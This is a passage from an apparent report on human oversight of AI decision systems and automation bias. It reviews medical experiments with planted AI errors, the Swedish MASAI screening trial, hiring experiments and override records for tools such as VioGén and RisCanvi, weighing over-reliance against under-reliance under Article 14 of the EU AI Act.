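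Telling an overseer to be more critical changes her criterion but not her sensitivity, which depends on what she knows and what information she has. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly separate the two kinds of loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions for it. In an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, participants had followed the AI somewhat too often, which lowered their performance only slightly, while following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

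A change in criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before saying yes, can also go unnoticed. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had a tool for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. A forensic analyst with the same shift would name more innocent suspects and miss fewer guilty ones, and her overall accuracy might not change. Benk and Miller add that experts are just as susceptible, but they base this on lay participants who knew more about the task and showed the same shift.

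An auditor who applies signal detection to office records may mistake an overseer's inability to act for reluctance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which covers what overseers can notice and understand, from intervention, which covers their opportunity, capability and resources to stop or change an output. For example, a clerk who spots a wrong score but needs a manager's signature to override it will appear reluctant in the log. Asking her to record her doubts separately from her decision would show whether she failed to see the error, chose not to act or was unable to.

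### When the system is better than its overseer

So far over-reliance has meant accepting an output that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this an outcome-graded standard and contrast it with a strategy-graded one, which depends on whether following the advice was sensible given what the person knew. Someone who is unsure of an answer and follows a usually reliable system has acted sensibly even if the system is wrong this time. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than people, which is closer to the strategy-graded standard. Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform each of them alone.

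These standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Guo and colleagues note that people with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. But researchers who judge reliance by outcome find that most of the remaining mistakes came from people accepting wrong outputs, and conclude that they followed the advice too much.

The case for deference is strong when the system is much more accurate than the person. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if the system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, following it every time gives the best performance. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that people who can detect some errors perform best when they demand less evidence of a problem if the system raises an alarm and more if it does not, so leaning towards the output is part of good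 judgment. Many AI systems exist because someone expected them to decide better than experts, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes, so it is odd to rely on those experts to correct them.

An overseer who is less accurate than a system on average can still be right where the system is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions of knowledge, long-text reading, fact-checking and deception. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority answer of people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would have scored about 78%. When the researchers used both sides' confidence to choose, they scored 69.3%, so confidence was little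 help in identifying where the people were right. Specialists might have done better than online recruits, and a stronger model would probably have left them less to correct.

The opposing view is that oversight also serves accountability and people's rights. Berger and colleagues cite accountability as a reason to keep a person in charge even of systems that match or outperform experts. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that one could also judge reliance ethically, because people have a duty of oversight when the stakes are high. Rights matter too. A fraud tool with 99% accuracy may make nearly all its mistakes about people with foreign names. An overseer who corrects half of these mistakes but adds some errors elsewhere may lower accuracy and still leave the office treating people more fairly. Giving some errors more weight than others can account for part of this, but not for a claimant's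 interest in having someone consider her explanation, which she has even if the score is right.

The argument from rights justifies giving something up for oversight, but it does not excuse a poor overseer. If she overrides correct decisions at random, the people affected have rights too. The argument for deference depends on p being known and constant. Suppose a change to the application form reduces the ranking tool's accuracy from 99% to 80%. The required ratio falls from 99 to 4, and a recruiter who had good reason to accept everything last month now has good reason to check the scores. She cannot detect this change from her own acceptance rate, so someone has to keep comparing a random sample of scores with the full files, including scores that nobody has questioned.

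## Experiments in medicine

Researchers in medicine have many cases with a known right answer, because a biopsy or a later test often confirms what a patient had. Doctors have also used decision-support software for decades, including programs that interpret electrocardiograms and warn about prescriptions.

### Older clinical software

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011; in print 2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. Most research on clinical decision-support software found that it improved performance overall, but the reviewers criticised this research for often overlooking the new errors the software could introduce.

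The review pooled the results and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 of 100 cases wrong, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25. Rosbach and colleagues report that the review also found that clinicians gave up a correct judgment for the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the medical field. They list five healthcare studies that measured this. The studies date from 1999 to 2006, and most did not involve reading images.

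### Mammograms with simulated advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen every suggestion. The first ten were all correct, which gave the supposed product some credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

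| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, a mistake that can lead to needless further tests. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average. This group resisted best, but it included only five radiologists.

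Inexperienced radiologists were 80% accurate when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. This gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The two effects can't be separated because the researchers didn't measure how the radiologists did without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have scored 40%, right suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

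Another team, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, included this baseline in an experiment that showed clinicians patient cases with predictions and explanations from an AI model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, their accuracy rose by over four percentage points with a standard model and fell by about nine with a systematically biased one.

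The baseline also matters for omission errors, which Dratsch and colleagues could not study because their system always made a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the same people read the same images both ways. The result resembles that of the 1999 flight experiment, in which students with an aid missed events that it did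 not announce.

### Physicians with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice would still mislead doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of AI. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

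Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a control group, which had access to unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot based on a 2024 OpenAI model. For the other 22, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Both groups could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and could also use conventional reference sources. About 70% of the physicians in each group looked at ChatGPT's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

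Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The control group scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the other.

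These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the overall difference of 11.6 points implies a difference of about 23 points on the other three. The difference would be larger still among physicians who read the advice.

The trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune. It does not show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group to compare them with. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians with the flawed version did worse than those with the sound one, but they may still have done as well as they would have done alone. (The group has since tried a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning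 Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians.)

### Whether any wrong information would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that any wrong information would have lowered the physicians' scores. A doctor who reads a misleading referral letter will probably also do worse than one who reads an accurate letter, but that is not automation bias. On this view, Qazi and colleagues showed that bad information leads to bad diagnoses, which has little to do with AI.

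Some evidence supports the objection. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent with either label.

A trial that settled the question for ChatGPT would need at least three groups working on the same cases. One would receive no advice, another the flawed recommendations labelled as ChatGPT's, and a third the same text labelled as a senior colleague's. Suppose physicians scored 75% without advice and 65% with the colleague's. If they also scored 65% with ChatGPT's, the objection would be right, and the ten-point drop would be the ordinary effect of bad advice. If they scored 55% with ChatGPT's, the further ten-point drop would be due to the belief that the advice came from a machine.

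The researchers would also have to record what the physicians checked, because the groups could score equally but behave differently. Physicians might look up a colleague's suggestion before accepting it, but accept ChatGPT's without looking anything up. If consulting the advice remained optional, the researchers would have to compare everyone in each group. Comparing only the physicians who chose to consult it could mislead, because they may be the ones who find the cases hardest.

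The answer would matter for training. If doctors follow bad advice from any source, a course on the weaknesses of language models would address only part of the problem, and general practice in testing a diagnosis might help more. The answer matters less for the AI Act, because its definition of automation bias does not depend on whether people would rely on a colleague just as much.

### Judgments before and after advice

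Two studies from 2025 recorded what clinicians thought before they saw any advice, and the results were very different.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 general practitioners, trainees and medical students in Sweden. Each photograph came with the same story of a small child with earache and stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. The participants had to decide whether the eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then went through the photographs again with probabilities that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI system's output.

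In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw an AI rating and could revise their own. The researchers made the AI rating wrong on five randomly chosen lesions, and had told the dermatologists beforehand that the AI was about 80% accurate.

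The table shows the results. Some of the percentages follow from the counts that the researchers published.

| | Eardrums | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 86% | 79% |
| Clinicians' accuracy, before and after advice | 64% → 75% | 64% → 65% |
| The same, where the AI was right | 67% → 83% | 67% → 70% |
| The same, where the AI was wrong | 41% → 25% | 51% → 44% |
| Correct judgments abandoned after wrong advice | 54% | 14% |

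In the eardrum study, when the AI disagreed with a participant's correct answer, the participant abandoned that answer more than half the time. Participants still did much better overall with the AI. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the pictures a second time, because the round without AI always came first and no group repeated the test without AI.

The eardrum results also cast doubt on how much experience protects people. With wrong advice, doctors with at least 11 years of experience were right 36% of the time and medical students 17%, much as in the mammography experiment. But the doctors had started at 56% and the students at 35%, so they lost 20 and 18 percentage points respectively, and the students lost more in proportion to where they started. The very experienced radiologists may likewise have done better with wrong suggestions partly because they were already better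 at reading mammograms.

The dermatologists, by contrast, relied on the AI too little. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. They would have scored 79% by accepting every output, but they scored 65%. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from confidently wrong to unsure got no credit. But even their ratings moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's on average. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less.

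Sánchez describes a randomised trial of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in which under-reliance also appears to have limited doctors' performance. Doctors who could use the model scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that some doctors had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression or had written poor prompts.

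### Other specialties

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system, so the errors were ones that real software makes. The system was highly accurate on about half the image patches and made substantial errors on the rest. The pathologists abandoned correct estimates in 7% of all their assessments with AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the 54% in the eardrum study, which would be about 3% if calculated the same way. The dermatologists' rate would be 1.5%. Such rates depend heavily on how often the AI is wrong, so a low rate can result from accurate software as well as from careful doctors.

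Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. Twenty-one clinicians each assessed four real cases, two of them with the software. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. However, the published percentages imply that the software was wrong in only ten assessments, four of them by trainees. Clinicians' overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

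*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond et al., 2025) reports a study of 94 student and qualified radiographers using an AI system that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Participants saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the image showed an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study. Each person saw only three examinations, which gave them little opportunity to learn when the system fails.

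For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. The participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of its right ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones and the researchers told them after every case whether the AI had been right. The true acceptance rates may have been a little higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

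In a review of the field, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that AI tools only sometimes improve clinicians' decisions, and that the reason is often unclear. These experiments differ in too many ways to show why dermatologists ignored advice that family doctors would probably have followed. The dermatologists' greater experience, the way they entered their ratings and the stated accuracy of the AI could all have contributed.

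### The Swedish screening trial

The largest study of the subject, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme called MASAI, had much more favourable results. It included about 106,000 women, who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

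In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that in the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. Sánchez collects the results from the trial's three main publications.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
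|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Their number is the most important figure for automation bias, because they would often include cancers that the AI rated as harmless and the radiologist then overlooked. If radiologists had relaxed too much when the AI found nothing, the AI group might have had more interval cancers. It had about 82, against 93 in the standard group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's test that AI was not unacceptably worse. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% fewer readings.

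The percentage that rose from 73.8% to 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them did not benefit the women who had them. The researchers did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

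### How errors and benefits fit together

Planted errors can mislead clinicians badly in an experiment even though the same kind of software improves their results in practice. The experiment mainly measures what happens when the AI is wrong, while a trial like MASAI measures the average over all cases, most of which the AI gets right.

If p is again the AI's accuracy, g the clinicians' gain in accuracy when it is right and l their loss when it is wrong, the overall change compared with working alone is

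change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

In the eardrum study, the AI was right in 18 of 21 cases. Participants gained 16 points in those cases and lost 16 in the other three. Because wrong outputs were one-sixth as common as right ones, the net gain averaged over all 21 cases was about 11.4 points (13.7 − 2.3). The dermatologists gained about 3 points on 19 lesions and lost 7 on the other five, so their net gain was small.

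Screening could work in the same way. Suppose the AI flags the cancer in 90 of 100 women with breast cancer. If the flags raise radiologists' detection rate on those 90 by 11 percentage points, the radiologists find about ten more cancers. If their detection rate on the other ten falls by 32 points, as it did among the British readers, they miss about three cancers that they would have found alone. Overall, they find nearly seven more cancers, about the same as the improvement in Sweden. The 90 and the 11 are invented, and nobody measured how the Swedish radiologists responded to the AI's errors. But the example shows that serious automation bias is compatible with the trial's results.

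The gains and losses also fall on different women, so the gains do not compensate those who are harmed. In this example, the AI helps to find cancer in ten women, but three others are wrongly given the all-clear because of how their radiologists used it.

MASAI therefore provides good evidence for using the AI in this programme, but little evidence that the radiologists catch its mistakes. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the human readers added. Even if patients are better off on average, readers who correct almost nothing may not provide effective oversight under Article 14.

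Sánchez offers a possible reason why AI has helped more with images than with written cases. A radiologist can quickly check a marked area by looking at it again. The same is true in colonoscopy, where software that points out growths raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly, and it does not explain the mammography experiment, in which radiologists could look again at every image and still followed the wrong category.

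### From the experiment to the clinic

Simulated advice lets researchers control exactly when the AI is wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of real software. An invented error can be easier to spot than a real one, or more persuasive if it is designed to mislead. Küper and colleagues chose their wrong outputs without regard to difficulty. In the eardrum study, the wrong outputs fell on pictures that participants had already found harder without AI. This may be closer to practice if software and doctors tend to struggle with the same cases, and it leaves fewer correct judgments for the AI to overturn.

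The error rates in these studies are also high. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, on half the cases given to the planted-error group in the Pakistan study, and on 52% of the cases that the nurses and physicians judged. Researchers need many errors to get a reliable result from a few dozen people. It is hard to say in which direction this skews the results. Frequent errors can make participants suspicious, so they may check more than they would at work. People may also find errors harder to catch when they are rare, because someone who has seen 200 correct outputs has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

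A high error rate can also make human review look more useful than it would be in practice. The nurses and physicians were right to accept or reject in 66% of cases, while accepting everything would have been right in only 48%. If they accepted correct output and rejected incorrect output at the same rates with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 80% of cases, ten points worse than accepting everything. The newest models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o did, which widens this gap between experiment and practice.

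Short written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. The participants in Pakistan could not examine a patient, order a blood test or wait a day to see whether a symptom changed, and any of these might have exposed a planted error. But they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case without interruptions and knew that researchers would assess them. Nobody would be harmed if they were wrong. A tired doctor on a busy ward might check less, or more because a patient's life was at stake. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that the usual measures, including reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task, often fail to show when AI systems are useful to clinicians.

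The evidence is also uneven, as Sánchez points out, because the benefits of AI are supported by large trials and the harms by small or artificial studies. But researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so the weak evidence of harm is a poor reason to conclude that AI is safe.

Some evidence of harm comes from patient care. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that computers had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That share is far below the error rates in the mammography experiment, but these clinicians were treating real patients.

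## Evidence from public administration, policing and hiring

Job centres and recruitment agencies rarely have a test, like a biopsy in medicine, that later shows whether a decision was right. Researchers studying officials and recruiters have therefore mostly measured how far people follow a system's advice and which applicants lose out when they do. The results vary even more than those in medicine.

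### Advice that matches a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The Pakistan trial with ChatGPT did not include this comparison.

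In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The result was the same in the second experiment, which had 904 participants and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

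The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. As before, participants did not defer more to the algorithm, but they also showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had checked childcare benefit claims using an algorithm with discriminatory results. This may explain the finding, but the experiment could not test it, and the earlier effect may not extend to civil servants. Of the two experiments that tested for selective adherence, only the one without civil servants supported it.

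The finding on automation bias is also narrow, because people who follow an algorithm as often as they follow an expert may still be following both too much.

*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who rely on their intuition in this way can stop a bad recommendation if that intuition is sound, but if it is prejudiced, they will also reject the recommendations that could have corrected it.

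### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment on hiring and lending decisions by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs.

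The applicants were members of the public who had earlier solved as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

One group of professionals decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told both AI groups which system they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

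Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, and on average the professionals earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias.

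The advice still changed who was chosen, even though the professionals ignored much of it. Without AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair system. The generic system turned it into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. An auditor who looked only at how often the professionals ignored the advice might have underestimated the harm a biased system could do.

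The Commission's own summaries of this result differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. Both are accurate, because the overseers followed both systems to the same small extent.

Gaudeul and colleagues also say that participants overrode the fair system partly to fit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. This resembles selective adherence. However, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much without AI, so the advice does not seem to have made them more prejudiced or given them more opportunity to act on their prejudices.

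In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants described their job as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

### Participants who copied the bias

An experiment on CV screening in the United States had almost the opposite result. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers excluded rounds in which a participant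 chose him.

Participants therefore had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. They did the first round without AI, and in the other rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such CVs, and also reversed it to favour non-white candidates. The table shows estimates for well-paid jobs from the researchers' statistical model.

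| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. Even those who considered the recommendations poor were influenced. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

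The candidates in this experiment were about equally good, so no single choice was clearly wrong, and a participant who could not decide lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The discrimination is visible only across many such choices, and each participant saw one round with moderate bias and one with extreme bias. A recruiter who screens candidates for one post at a time may have similar difficulty seeing it.

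The participants were also not recruiters, and their decisions had no effect on real hiring. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that previous hiring experience made a difference, but most participants had little of it. Expertise did matter in a study of prison releases, *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024). According to its 2022 preprint, participants chosen for their background predicted reoffending more accurately than online workers who did the same task under the same conditions.

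Several differences could explain why the American participants followed the AI and the European professionals mostly did not. The professionals had to state their own criteria before they saw any applicants, and knew whether their system took gender and nationality into account. Their applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose one over another. The Americans had little time, chose between nearly equal applicants, and believed the study was about efficiency and how well AI agreed with people. No experiment has varied these conditions one by one.

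### Override records from Poland and Spain

Field records can show what officials do when the decisions are real. They are less detailed than experiments, because an office usually records only whether someone changed the score.

Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave every answer 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch. The total put the person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

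Staff reportedly changed few of the profiles, but HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

Spain's VioGén system helps the police assess the danger to women who report domestic violence. Officers enter a woman's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a risk score from none to extreme. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score if they think the risk is higher, but that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The score affects how much protection the woman gets. At the lowest levels officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they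 give her an alarm button.

The 95% figure has circulated widely. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* repeats it and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. Eticas, which audits algorithms, examined the system from outside after the Spanish ministry did not act on its offer of a free internal audit. The 95% figure dates from 2014 and may not describe what officers do now, because the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

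Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Prison and justice professionals make the final parole decision and may disagree with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the professionals' assessment nevertheless seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas likewise says that people mostly seem to accept the result by default.

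### Why few overrides do not prove bias

Daniel Martínez Cristóbal, of Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, writes that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. The override records are consistent with his claim, but they could also come from careful officials who usually agree with the score. The acceptance rate of the recruiter with the ranking tool is ambiguous in the same way.

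It may be sensible for officials to agree with RisCanvi. Carlos Castillo, a researcher who studies the tool, describes it in the annual record of ICREA, a Catalan research institution, as about as accurate as human experts, more lenient than they are, and useful for making consistent decisions. If he is right, a prisoner might do worse with an official who insisted on her own view.

Overriding a tool more often can also fail to improve predictions. In the US federal supervision system, which monitors people after conviction, officers may use their own judgment to depart from the risk level that an assessment tool assigns. Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that these departures did not improve predictions of who would reoffend.

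An override count can also miss disagreement. The VioGén figures record whether officers raised a score, so an officer who thought a score was too high would appear to have agreed with it. Officials who enter the data may be able to change the result before it appears. HIIG notes that the Polish interview question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. An interviewer who wanted a different profile for someone could have chosen the answer that produced it, and the records would show no override.

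When officials do accept scores against their better judgment, the cause may be external. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how frontline staff oversaw it.

### What the records would have to include

Error rates would show whether officials kept the right scores, but they are hard to obtain because the decision affects the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's score and the police protect her, her husband may not attack her again. The higher score would then be counted as the officer's error, although it may have prevented an attack.

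The statistics on RisCanvi have a different weakness. Eticas cites an official study in which 42.7% of prisoners with a high or medium risk of violence did not reoffend. A perfectly calibrated tool could produce this result, because a person with a 57% risk of reoffending has a 43% chance of not doing so. The study also had detailed RisCanvi data on only 410 prisoners, who had received temporary release in 2010.

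An independent panel could avoid part of this problem by assessing a random sample of files without seeing the scores. Its members could still make mistakes, but their assessments would not depend on whether the police had protected the woman.

Time per case would show whether officials had any opportunity to disagree. According to the auditors' text on VioGén in the AI Incident Database, officers raise risk scores in only 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. An officer's workload doesn't reduce the danger to the woman, so if the cases are otherwise similar, overworked officers probably leave some scores unchanged that they would have raised with more time. This difference is better evidence of a problem than the low overall rate of increases. It could still mislead if busy stations handle different cases, so the police would need to compare busy and quiet shifts at the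 same station.

Officials can sometimes check a score properly in a short time. A VioGén officer has already interviewed the woman when the score appears, and may need only a few seconds to see that it matches the officer's own assessment. But a Catalan official who opens an unfamiliar file and accepts the score just as quickly has probably not checked it.

Recording the officer's judgment before she sees the score, as in the two-step experiments, would distinguish these possibilities. If officers first judged the risk to be higher than the software did in 200 of 1,000 cases but raised only 50 scores, they deferred to the software in 150 cases that the override rate does not show.

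The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

### Disputed answers and absent people

Better records would not settle every case, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which decision was right. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring task, adding gender and nationality raised the model's accuracy in internal tests from about 85% (the fair model) to about 91% (the generic model). A professional who overrode the generic model to avoid discriminating against a woman might therefore pick someone who solved fewer sums. That is under-reliance if judged by performance, but it may be what an overseer should do under Article 14, whose purpose includes protecting fundamental rights.

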